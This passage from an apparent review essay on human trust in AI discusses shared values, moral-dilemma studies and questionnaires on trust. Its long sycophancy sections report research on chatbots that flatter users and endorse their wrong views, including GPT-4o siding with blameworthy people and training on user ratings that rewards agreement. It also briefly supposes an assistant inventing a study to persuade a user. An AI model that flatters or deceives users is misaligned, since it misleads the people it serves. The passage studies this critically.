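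The experiment also separates shared values from calculation less well than it seems to. Suppose a participant gives health a weight of 0.7 and time a weight of 0.3. In the scheme Bhat and colleagues used for their simulations, she loses 10 × 0.7 = 7 points if she enters a threatened site unprotected, and 10 × 0.3 = 3 points whenever she sends the armoured robot. If the chance of a threat is 60%, going in unprotected has an expected loss of 4.2 points, so she should send the robot. An agent with the opposite weights would calculate an expected loss of 1.8 points for going in and 7 for sending the robot, so it would recommend going in.

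Even if both assess the threat perfectly, over 100 such sites the agent's advice will be wrong by her standards at the 60 that contain a threat and right at the other 40. By the agent's own standards, the advice will be right at all 100. Their differing priorities therefore look to her like poor performance, and she could lose trust in the agent by tallying its results, without forming any view of its values.

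In Bhat and colleagues' simulations, a mismatch of priorities between the person and the agent had little effect on trust when threats were rare, but greatly reduced it when they were common. Trust could also be low when priorities matched, because the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome. If both were extremely averse to risk, the agent kept recommending the armoured robot at sites that usually turned out to be safe, which the person saw as a waste of time.

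### Cars that make the same moral choice

A stronger test would randomly vary a system's moral choice while keeping its driving or medical skill the same. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2020) did this in *Trust in Autonomous Cars*, using dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Participants said what they would want a driver to do. They then read about a self-driving car, or in some versions a human driver, that made the same choice or the opposite one, and rated their trust in that car or driver.

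Saving the larger number is the utilitarian choice because, in utilitarianism, the right act is the one that brings about the greatest overall good. Deontology treats morality as a set of duties, and the deontological choice is to refuse to harm someone deliberately, even to save more people. Yokoi's thesis brings together six experiments with this design, three of them from *Trust in Autonomous Cars*.

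| Participants | The choice | What most wanted | Did a match raise trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 students | Hit five people, or swerve and hit one | Swerve (about 80%) | Yes |
| 71 students | Hit five people, or swerve and hit a woman and a baby | Stay on course (about 80%) | No clear effect |
| 196 people | The same | Stay on course (about 60%) | No clear effect |
| 270 students | Hit two people, or swerve and hit one | Swerve (about 70%) | Yes |
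| 605 university graduates | A medical AI treats one patient already in hospital, or two who arrive later | Treat the first patient (about 80%) | Yes |
| 609 university graduates | A repeat of the woman-and-baby dilemma | Not stated in the summary | Yes |

These are the best experiments on the shared-values account, because participants did not choose whether the system would agree with them. Concern for their own safety can't easily explain the results, since the car had to choose between people in the road. The null results may partly reflect small samples, as the large repeat found an effect. But 128 people were enough to show a strong effect in the first experiment, so a shared refusal to harm probably influences trust less reliably than a shared wish to save more people.

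Even when a car made the deontological choice that participants wanted, they trusted it less than a human driver who made the same choice. In the repeat experiment, this was partly because they thought the car could not feel sympathy for the victims. People seem to care about how a driver reaches a decision as well as what the decision is.

Yokoi acknowledges that the experiments did not compare moral agreement with safety or accurate driving, so they can't show how much moral agreement matters relative to either. Manufacturers also couldn't easily use the findings to win trust, because any fixed policy would lose trust with some passengers. Most people wanted the car to swerve in one dilemma and to stay on course in another, and a sizeable minority disagreed each time.

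### Advisers who would sacrifice one person

Many people now ask chatbots for advice on moral questions. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied how people respond to human and artificial advisers that recommend sacrificing one person to save several. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people expected AI to be more utilitarian than human advisers and trusted it less when it gave utilitarian advice.

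According to Digital Journal, participants put more trust in advisers who followed moral rules, especially when the alternative was to harm someone directly. They also rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI advisers that gave the same advice.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Yokoi and Nakayachi's first experiment, in which most participants wanted the car to save the five and trusted it more if it did. Yokoi and Nakayachi compared systems that agreed with a participant to systems that didn't, while Myers and Everett compared utilitarian advisers to other advisers. A person could trust an adviser more for agreeing with her and still be uneasy about its willingness to sacrifice someone.

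Such unease is reasonable. A patient might accept that saving five lives is better than saving one, yet avoid a surgeon who would take her organs to save five others. Trust concerns what the other party will do next, and she may be the one harmed. An adviser with a firm rule against harming people offers her protection that one who weighs up every case does not.

Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with the adviser in the future. They did not conclude from one acceptable verdict that it shared their values. Apparently, they would not have made the inference the pharmacist made when she went from the salesman to the caller.

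People may respond differently to an actual conversation than to the idea of AI moral advice. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a human expert's. The manner of the advice matters too. PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people saw a warm chatbot as generally more trustworthy when little was at stake. In severe dilemmas, they thought a competent-sounding chatbot was more capable of moral judgement, particularly when it recommended the utilitarian option. This is compatible with Myers and Everett, since people can believe an adviser is capable of moral judgement and still not want to follow it.

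### Performance trust and moral trust

Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, the expectation that a system will work reliably and accurately, from moral trust. Moral trust combines the belief that a system is ethical, meaning that it follows moral norms and tries to do good, with the belief that it is sincere. They think sincerity mattered less for early algorithms but has become important now that chatbots have a reputation for "lying" when they produce false statements.

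The two kinds of trust can diverge widely, as they do for autonomous weapons. These weapons could be more efficient than soldiers on a battlefield, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. *The dynamics of human trust in AI* (Song and Hu, 2026) proposes a similar division into instrumental trust and value trust, and a research programme to measure each and track how it changes over time.

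A common questionnaire on trust in automation combines questions about a system's reliability and its integrity in one scale. An accurate but unscrupulous system can therefore get the same score as a well-meaning but unreliable one. How much each kind of trust contributes to overall trust also varies between AI systems.

Moral trust differs somewhat from value similarity. If an assistant declines to discuss contraception for religious reasons its makers have explained, the pharmacist may be sure that it is honest and follows its principles consistently, but not share those principles. Mayer and colleagues would count this disagreement against the assistant's integrity, even though it never misled her.

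### When a system breaks a norm

Trust based on values should be vulnerable to breaches of those values. The standard experiments are in *Removing the shadow of suspicion* (2004), by Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks. Participants judged an applicant for an accounting job who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a former client. In some versions the accusation was that the applicant hadn't known the tax rules well enough (a lapse of competence), and in others that the applicant had broken them on purpose (a breach of integrity).

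An apology repaired trust better than a denial after the lapse of competence, but a denial worked better after the alleged breach of integrity. This is because people judge competence and integrity differently. Competent people make mistakes now and then, so one error is weak evidence of incompetence. Honest people seldom cheat, while dishonest people behave well whenever it suits them, so a proven deception is strong evidence of dishonesty that later good behaviour does little to offset, and an apology confirms that the deception happened.

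The asymmetry also follows from simple probabilities. Suppose a competent system is right 90% of the time and an incompetent one 60%. One error multiplies the odds that the system is incompetent by four, and it takes between three and four correct answers to cancel it. Now suppose an honest system deceives its user 1% of the time when deception would be advantageous, and a dishonest one 20%. One deception multiplies the odds that the system is dishonest by 20, and it takes about 14 honest answers to cancel it. Those answers count only if deception would have been advantageous, and such occasions may be rare and hard for the user to recognise. How trust recovers after ordinary errors is therefore a poor guide to how it recovers after a deception.

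It is less clear whether the same holds for machines. In 2019 Sarah Sebo, Priyanka Krishnamurthi and Brian Scassellati had 82 people play a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise to them. The robot presented this as a failure of either competence or integrity, and then either apologised or denied it. Participants were most likely to retaliate when the robot presented it as a failure of integrity and then denied it. This may be consistent with the accountant experiment, even though the results appear to be opposite, because the players had just seen the robot break its promise, and Kim and colleagues also found that a denial backfires when evidence of guilt later appears.

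When an AI model fails, people must first decide what kind of failure it was. Suppose the pharmacist's AI assistant cites a study that does not exist. If she thinks this is how language models malfunction, she will see it as a lapse of competence, and a better search tool might restore her trust. If she thinks the assistant invented the study to win her over, she will doubt everything it says that she can't check. The output is the same either way, and she can't see any motive that would tell her which explanation is right.

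Trust in a machine may also be easier to repair than trust in a person, because a developer can retrain or replace a model within weeks, whereas a person's character changes slowly. If the pharmacist regards the new version as a different party, the old deception no longer counts against it. To be consistent, she would also have to disregard the old version's good conduct and start again. But an apology is probably worth less from a chatbot than from a person, because a chatbot can apologize after every complaint without it or anyone else giving anything up. Researchers could test these possibilities by having an AI system make the same false statement to all participants, then giving a randomly chosen half of them evidence that its developer had trained it to mislead.

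### Telling users about honesty and fairness

Some designers try to establish an AI system's integrity in advance by including statements about it in the system's output. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman returned to the subject in 2024 with Carolina Centeio Jorge, in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*. Their 160 participants estimated the calories in plates of food with help from an AI agent. Different versions of the agent gave explanations that stressed honesty about its capability, transparency about how it reached its decision, or fairness, which involved pointing out possible biases in its data or algorithm.

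The explanations that stressed fairness led to appropriate trust more often than those that stressed honesty or transparency. But participants' own trust ratings grew and recovered better with the honesty explanations.

An explanation about bias may help because it contains information about the task. A participant who learns from the agent that its data include few Asian dishes knows to be careful with a plate of noodles. A declaration of honesty doesn't help participants judge a particular plate unless it also includes where the system is weak. A dishonest system can make the same declaration, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of the system's integrity.

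### Whether a model has values to share

One objection to trust based on shared values is that a model has no values to share. If that is right, a pharmacist who thinks her AI assistant cares about privacy has mistaken a pattern in its output for a conviction. This objection differs from philosophers' doubt about whether a machine can be trusted at all. Someone could accept that people trust machines and still hold that trust based on shared values always rests on a false belief.

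The objection is right about one kind of evidence, the moral arguments a model writes. A model can write a moving defence of patient privacy and, given other instructions, an equally moving argument against it, so neither text shows how it would act. A person who argued both sides equally well would at least have her own view, and her friends could find out what it was.

But norm-based trust does not require the trusted party to believe in the norm. Football players who trust a referee expect him to apply the offside rule to both teams, but they don't need to know whether he thinks it is a good rule. In the same way, the pharmacist can expect an assistant to keep to a norm she accepts, regardless of what, if anything, lies behind its conduct, provided she knows what the norm is and can find out whether the assistant follows it.

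Some developers now publish the norms their AI models are meant to follow. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude models should not tell even white lies, and businesses that deploy them may restrict what they do for users but may not turn them against users' interests. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business and a user want different things, and prohibits a model from steering users in pursuit of the model's own agenda.

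These documents let people tell whether an AI system has broken its developer's rules or is following rules they disagree with. Suppose the pharmacist's assistant conceals that it favours one manufacturer. Its developer could reply that the assistant was working as intended, unless the pharmacist, a journalist or an auditor can point to a published rule that it violated. The documents also give users some continuity when a new model replaces an old one, because the developer has said which norms still apply.

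A published document still states only what a developer intends, so its benefit depends on somebody checking whether the developer acts on it. Everett and colleagues report critics' concern about "ethics-washing", in which companies signal moral responsibility while avoiding substantive commitments, and warn that labels for trustworthy AI could produce unwarranted trust. A rule such as "respect the user's interests" also leaves much to interpretation, and few users will read a long document before asking a question.

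Even a good check can miss rare breaches. Suppose an auditor tests a model in 300 situations that tempt it to break a rule, and it never does. A model that breaks the rule 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time, so the auditor can't confidently rule out rates just below 1%. In a hospital system that handles 10,000 such situations a year, that could mean nearly 100 breaches. The tests also have to resemble real use, including the instructions the hospital has added. Even so, they provide better evidence than the pharmacist's single refusal to a salesman, and they don't require the auditor to settle what the model believes.

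### Reliance when competence stays the same

Suppose the pharmacist learns that her assistant shares her priorities, but its knowledge of drugs has not changed. Whether she should rely on it more depends on what she asks. In the earlier rule for weighing reliance, p is the probability that the assistant is right. If she asks whether two drugs interact, shared values don't change p, as long as the assistant honestly reports what it finds. If she asks whether to delay a treatment to confirm the dose, the right answer depends partly on how much delay is acceptable to reduce the risk. An assistant that weighs risk and delay as she does is more likely to give the answer she would reach after careful thought, so p is higher.

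If a user trusts an assistant about what matters most because it seems to share her values, there is a risk that she will also trust it on questions of fact. Her trust would then lack functional specificity, meaning that it would not distinguish between the assistant's different functions. An assistant can also appear to share her values merely by agreeing with her.

Some evidence suggests that people's reliance on AI systems follows competence more than character. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) examined how a conversational AI system's warmth, and its tailoring of answers to the user, affected trust and reliance. The researchers recorded whether participants approved of an expert before and after talking with the system. In each condition, between 38% and 44% switched from approval to rejection. Trust in the system's competence was the only measured dimension of trust that significantly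 predicted reliance, after adjustment for where participants had started. The effect was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.209) and only just statistically significant, so the result does not rule out an influence from the other dimensions.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separates two things that value similarity might mean, agreement with a person's decision and agreement with her reasons. Its 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers answered each one. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, they replied as follows:

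- The fully aligned adviser said to go to the party, because being there shows care for the friend.
- The decision-aligned adviser also said to go, because it would demonstrate competence and strengthen the participant's reputation.
- The reason-aligned adviser said to stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

Participants most often said they would ask the reason-aligned adviser (40% of cases), followed by the fully aligned adviser (31%) and the decision-aligned one (29%). The researchers suggest that people may want an alternative that still respects what they care about.

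Another possible, less interesting explanation is that the study misjudged which adviser some participants agreed with. The researchers built the advisers using decisions inferred from each person's questionnaire rather than the person's actual choices. Someone who values friendship highly may still want to stay at home before an important presentation, in which case the adviser meant to disagree with her would have agreed.

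Participants then considered the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. They no longer preferred the reason-aligned adviser, and no adviser was reliably more popular than the others. Their choices depended more on how much control they would hand over. They declined all three advisers in 12% of cases when asked whom they would consult, and in 38% when asked whom they would allow to act on their behalf. Both questions concerned the same six tasks, which included answering a hostile public comment and screening job applicants.

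Sharing some of a person's values was therefore not enough to make her delegate. But the study can't show how much shared values contribute, because every adviser shared either the participant's favoured decision or her reasons. Participants with the strongest preferences between the competing values were also the least willing to accept help with some tasks. They declined to let any adviser draft a message in 41% of cases, compared with 16% among those with the weakest preferences, although the researchers had built all three advisers around each participant's values.

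## Agreement and flattery as false signs of shared values

Suppose a pharmacist tells her AI assistant that doctors prescribe antibiotics too readily, and it replies that her concern is well founded. She takes this as its own judgement, concludes that it shares her values, and trusts its next answer more. But if it would have agreed just as warmly with a colleague who thinks doctors are too cautious, it has only repeated her opinion. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user regardless of the merits.

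Suppose an assistant that shares a user's priorities would agree with 90% of her opinions, and one with different priorities would agree with 40%. If she starts by thinking these two kinds equally likely, five agreements in a row raise her estimate that the assistant shares her priorities to 98%. But she has left out a third kind, the flatterer, which agrees with everybody. If she had thought all three equally likely, the same five agreements would leave a 62% chance that the assistant is a flatterer and only a 37% chance that it shares her priorities, so unbroken agreement should make her suspicious.

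Good reasoning may not completely protect a user from being misled by an AI system's agreement. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes research that modelled an ideal reasoner, who revises her beliefs perfectly in response to new evidence. Even she was vulnerable to a loop in which an AI system endorses her hunch, she becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, and the system endorses that too.

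### Telling sycophancy from justified agreement

Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI assistant whether a patient can take two drugs together, without giving her own view, and it correctly says no. If she had added that she believed the combination was dangerous, the assistant would have been justified in agreeing, because it gave the same answer without knowing her view. It would have been sycophantic if it had changed its answer to yes because she said she believed the combination was safe.

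Researchers make the same comparison in experiments. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) starts with multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly, then adds a sentence saying that the user, a neutral third party, an expert or an authoritative reference favors a wrong option. In another version, the model answers first, then the user asks "Are you sure?" and proposes a wrong answer.

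A model may have a good reason to change its answer, depending on whose opinion it is responding to. A professor's disagreement, for example, is some evidence that the model was wrong. But a model that was weighing evidence would give more weight to experts than to novices, and would treat the user's opinion the same as someone else's. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) instead found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed, and that "I believe" produced more agreement than "They believe".

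*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases involving medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. The smaller figure is the better measure of harm, because the larger one includes cases where the user was right and the model switched to the correct answer.

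### Advice about personal conflicts

Questions about personal conflicts seldom have a known right answer, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared AI models' responses with the judgement of other people. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, all from writers the community had blamed. Eleven AI models, tested between March and August 2025, sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

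The Decoder describes a writer who left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors there are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The preprint also reported two experiments on how such replies affect people, and Cheng and colleagues (2026) added a third when they published the work in *Science*. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the community had blamed them, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with the sycophantic replies, on scales with a maximum of 7.

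| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
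| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effect also appeared in the messages people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

When the adviser agreed with people about a quarrel, their trust in its capability rose almost as much as their trust in its morality. If the pharmacist reacts the same way, an assistant that sides with her against a rude colleague will also seem more reliable about drugs.

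These experiments probably overstate how much flattery increases trust, because they had no neutral condition. In the third, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people's dislike of being condemned. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition, and explain that people often read neutral replies as agreement. Also, nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so the sycophantic chatbot may sometimes have been right.

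Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint, people who had talked to the critical model mentioned objectivity about as often, so participants apparently could not tell an independent judgement from agreement with their own view. In the second experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on the judgements of people who thought the adviser more objective. Participants trusted the same reply less when the researchers attributed it to AI instead of a person, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

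### How user ratings reward agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the kinds of answers people rate highly become more common. If people rate agreement highly, this training can produce sycophancy without anybody intending it.

Suppose users are wrong in 30% of the conversations in which they state a view, and give a thumbs-up to 80% of replies that agree with them but only 60% of replies that don't. A model that agrees only when the user is right will get a thumbs-up 74% of the time, while one that always agrees will get one 80% of the time. Training on these ratings will therefore favour the model that always agrees, even though it endorses a false view in 30% of these conversations. People usually rate answers straight away, and the problem would shrink if they waited until they had found out whether the answers were right.

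The higher quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the assumption that people reward agreement. So does an incident from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. This is a company's explanation of one incident, but it suggests that ratings can cause sycophancy and that other training signals can restrain it. A developer that profits from return visits has less reason to strengthen those other signals.

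### Chatbots that match a user's politics

Political opinions test apparent shared values more directly, because people often see them as expressions of what they care about most. The preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design.

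In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the participant's view of gun control and another to question it. A third version discussed gun control without special instructions, and a fourth talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

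People preferred and chose to talk to chatbots that agreed with them. These conversations made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. A user may therefore think that a chatbot that shares her politics has no politics and is describing the issue accurately. This may be more dangerous than recognizing the shared politics, because she has less reason to look for another opinion.

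The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three AI models, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, and others only validated or disagreed. Attitudes changed mainly because of one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came mainly from validation. Removing the validation would therefore make a chatbot less pleasant but not necessarily less misleading.

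Everett and colleagues cite this preprint for the claim that people see sycophantic tools as more intelligent and moral. Its abstract instead reports that participants thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The trust ratings that Cheng and colleagues collected better support the claim about morality.

### Following wrong advice without liking it more

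Bo and colleagues measured whether people act on a sycophantic system's mistakes. Twenty-four students new to machine learning each tried to repair two faulty programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a chatbot that corrected misconceptions. The researchers designed the two chatbots to behave alike whenever the student was right.

Students over-relied on unhelpful replies in 47.4% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and in 3% of those with the chatbot that corrected them. They improved their programs significantly only with the latter. Yet they rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

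The 47.4% and 3% figures are shares of all interactions, and the sycophantic chatbot gave students more bad advice to follow. The gap between the figures therefore does not mean that flattery made students more than 15 times as gullible. To find out whether agreement makes people less critical, an experimenter would have to compare how often people accept equally wrong answers that support or contradict what they already think.

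Unlike in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy did not raise trust here. The equal ratings still matter, because trust did not fall even when the advice was much worse. The students had some opportunity to notice, since they could run their programs and see the results.

### When flattery lowers trust

People do not always welcome flattery, especially when they notice it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people in three samples to read conversations between a chatbot and a user and rate the chatbot. They found three components of perceived sycophancy: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's views without questioning them), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation).

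In the two samples that used the final scale, people who saw more obsequiousness trusted the chatbot less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and were less inclined to use it. Those who saw more excitement trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust (−0.01 and 0.02).

This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants trusted an agreeing adviser more. One possible reason is that Rehani and colleagues' participants read other people's conversations, and flattery is easier to recognise and less enjoyable when it is aimed at someone else. It is also uncertain whether the praise caused the distrust, because someone who already distrusted a chatbot might be quicker to call its praise "excessive". Researchers could test the first explanation by showing the same conversations to the people who took part in them and to strangers.

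A system can also disagree with its users without losing their trust. In Bo and colleagues' study, the chatbot that corrected students was no less popular than the one that echoed them, perhaps because it politely corrected technical errors rather than condemning anyone's conduct. Participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* preferred to consult an adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision, so developers may have an alternative to both flattery and condemnation.

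### When agreement is a reason to rely

A sycophantic assistant seems to share the values of whoever is using it, so an impression of shared values justifies relying on it only if the evidence doesn't depend on what the user has said she wants to hear. The assistant's refusal to help the salesman was better evidence than its agreement about antibiotics, because the refusal went against what the person it was dealing with wanted. The pharmacist can also ask for its view before she gives her own, or argue the opposite side in a fresh conversation and see whether it agrees with that too. These checks work less well if the assistant remembers earlier conversations or can guess her opinion from the way she phrases a question.

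Stating an opinion before asking a factual question can make a useful assistant not worth consulting. In the earlier example where the pharmacist lost 30 minutes to an error, accepting the assistant's answers took 4.5 minutes on average, against 6.5 for looking them up. Suppose her first guess is right 70% of the time, and the assistant repeats any guess she mentions. Its answers are then also right 70% of the time, instead of 85%, and accepting them takes nine minutes on average. She would do better to look up the drugs herself, but the assistant's agreement makes her feel that she has already checked.

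## The three accounts compared

Flattery can raise people's trust in an AI system while making its answers less useful to them. The account that best predicts how much people trust a system may therefore not be the one that leads them to rely on it well. Most large reviews cover what predicts trust. The main ones are meta-analyses, which average the effects found in many studies.

### What goes with higher trust

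One bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts. But soldiers never used SWORD, a robot sent to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations, in the field, because faults made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it. Hancock, Billings and colleagues give both examples in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), which combines studies published between 1996 and 2010 to find out what influences trust in robots. It sorts the possible factors by whether they concern the robot, the person or the environment. In 2016 Kristin Schaefer and three co-authors, including Hancock, published a similar analysis of trust in automation in general.

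| | Robots (2011) | Automation (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with trust, all factors | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Factors to do with the system | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Factors to do with the person | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Factors to do with the environment | 0.11 | Too few studies |
| Average effect in experiments, in standard deviations | 0.71 | 0.48 |

Of the robot-related factors, performance (such as reliability, false alarms and failures) had the strongest link with trust. The correlation was 0.34, so performance accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust. The results for factors relating to the person and the environment were compatible with no relationship, though they came from few studies. The experiments found larger effects. A difference of 0.71 standard deviations means that the average person in the more favourable condition trusts the robot more than about 76% of people in the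 less favourable one.

These figures suggest that performance affects trust more than the other factors researchers had measured by then, but a strong effect of performance fits the familiarity and calculation accounts equally well.

We can also learn almost nothing about interests or values from the figures, because none of the 21 topics Hancock and colleagues searched for was about who profits from a robot or whose priorities it follows. The topics included prior experience, personality, workload and failure rates. Personal factors may also matter more than the correlations suggest, since in the experiments on automation they had almost as large an effect (0.49) as factors to do with the system (0.53).

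In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2023) combined data from 65 articles on AI. They found that characteristics of the person, the system and their shared context all predicted trust. Reliability mattered, but so did anthropomorphism and other factors unrelated to a system's performance. According to Everett and colleagues, meta-analytic work also shows that people trust AI more when they think it follows benevolent rules.

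Kaplan and colleagues suggest that designers can use their findings to build systems that people trust more or less, as required. Predicting trust is not enough, because a designer who made an unreliable chatbot seem more human would be applying the findings correctly, but its users would be worse off.

People may also pay more attention to performance when they are unsure of it. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction* recommends that researchers concentrate on improving performance where users don't know how reliable a robot will be. But the recommendation comes from a statistical model that treats each kind of vulnerability separately, and a second model, which examined how the kinds relate to each other, was not significant. The evidence therefore does not establish that performance matters more under this kind of uncertainty than under others.

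### What the questionnaires can show

Meta-analyses can only combine what researchers have measured, and most researchers have measured beliefs about competence. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 articles from before December 2023 that used questionnaires about trust in AI. All but two asked about cognitive trust, which includes belief in a system's competence or reliability. Only 24 asked about affective trust, which includes belief in its benevolence or care. Thirteen did not clearly define trust. If researchers ask about reliability more often than benevolence, reliability will have more chances to show up as a cause of trust.

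Questionnaires also use different words for the same quality, and the same word for different qualities. Yosef Razin and Karen Feigh found more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems, and mapped the terms in the best-validated questionnaires onto each other. Of the 12 questionnaires that Everett and colleagues compare, six include statements about both performance and morality. One of the others has a section called "purpose" on whether the system's makers programmed it for the task, which a person could agree with even if the system was designed to cheat her.

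One questionnaire comes fairly close to covering the three accounts. It has separate sections on reliability, familiarity ("I have already used similar systems") and the developers' intentions ("The developers are trustworthy"). A researcher could use it to test whether general familiarity with AI predicts trust after controlling for beliefs about reliability, but couldn't use it to separate interests from values, because "trustworthy" covers both.

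The Trust in Automation Scale, a popular questionnaire from 2000, may be less dependable than its popularity suggests. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) noted that it had not yet been comprehensively validated, then ran two studies to test it.

It is also unclear how far people separate these judgements. Everett and colleagues cite research in which ratings of a chatbot's ability, benevolence and integrity formed a single factor, meaning they tended to rise and fall together. If so, a user who thinks a chatbot is clever will also tend to think it is kind and honest, and researchers will have trouble saying which belief led her to trust it.

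*Understanding affective trust in AI* reports the opposite pattern, in which cognitive and affective trust are distinct factors. In one of its studies, people rated four AI applications. In 21 of 24 tests, those who saw an application as more benevolent also had more affective trust in it, even after adjustment for cognitive trust and familiarity. This is good evidence that familiarity and perceived competence don't fully explain people's warmer feelings towards AI.

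An experiment in the same work was meant to raise perceived benevolence. Participants read about ten applications, described to some as "augmented intelligence" that collaborates with people and to others as "artificial intelligence". The description changed neither affective trust nor perceived benevolence. Because perceived benevolence did not change, the experiment could not show whether it produces trust. People may instead attribute good intentions to systems they already like.

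### Differences between systems and between countries

A single ranking of the accounts would also hide differences between kinds of AI. In a preprint described by Everett and colleagues, Claessens and Everett compared 20 AI systems. Higher ratings of performance and of morality were both associated with higher trust. Performance was the stronger indicator for systems such as Google Maps, and morality for systems such as autonomous killer drones.

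This makes sense if people ask what could go wrong. A map is most likely to fail by sending the driver the wrong way. The main fear with a drone is that it will select the wrong person, even if it hits the target it selected.

There may also be a statistical reason. If nearly everyone thinks a map is morally harmless, ratings of its morality barely vary, so they can't predict who trusts it. Drivers could still care about its morality. If they learned that the map sent them past shops that had paid for the traffic, their moral ratings would vary more and might start to predict trust. The preprint therefore shows which judgement currently distinguishes people who trust each system from people who don't, but not what would happen if the system's conduct changed.

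The AI meta-analysis supports the same conclusion. According to Everett and colleagues, performance predicted trust in every category of AI, but relatively more for plain algorithms and automated vehicles than for chatbots and robots in social settings. Even for vehicles, performance may not be the only thing that matters. In *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, Hurst and Sintov examined perceived integrity in four studies with 3,937 people in all. As the title indicates, they connect moral trust with support for policies on self-driving cars, though such support is only indirect evidence of trust.

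People's willingness to trust AI also depends on what it is for. In a 2025 survey of 48,340 people by Nicole Gillespie and others, almost half were willing to trust AI overall. They trusted AI in health care more than generative AI or AI used to manage staff. Each account could explain this. Patients know that tests and licences are normal in medicine, they have a lot to gain from a correct diagnosis, and they expect hospitals to put patients first. An employee may suspect that software for managing staff serves her employer. The survey can't show which of these reasons people had.

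In a survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries, respondents were more afraid of AI in an occupation when the abilities they expected it to have did not match those they thought the job required. A person may think an AI system is highly capable and still not want it as a judge, if she thinks judging requires different abilities.

Average trust in AI also varies widely between countries. Everett and colleagues describe a systematic review of more than 500 studies from 62 countries, in which average trust ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Trust was high in many Asian and Middle Eastern countries, while Germany and Japan were among the lower scorers. The reviewers attribute the differences to cultural values and people's experience of technology. Everett and colleagues suggest that people may also trust AI more where they trust their government to regulate it. These people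 would be relying on an institution rather than on their knowledge of the AI system.

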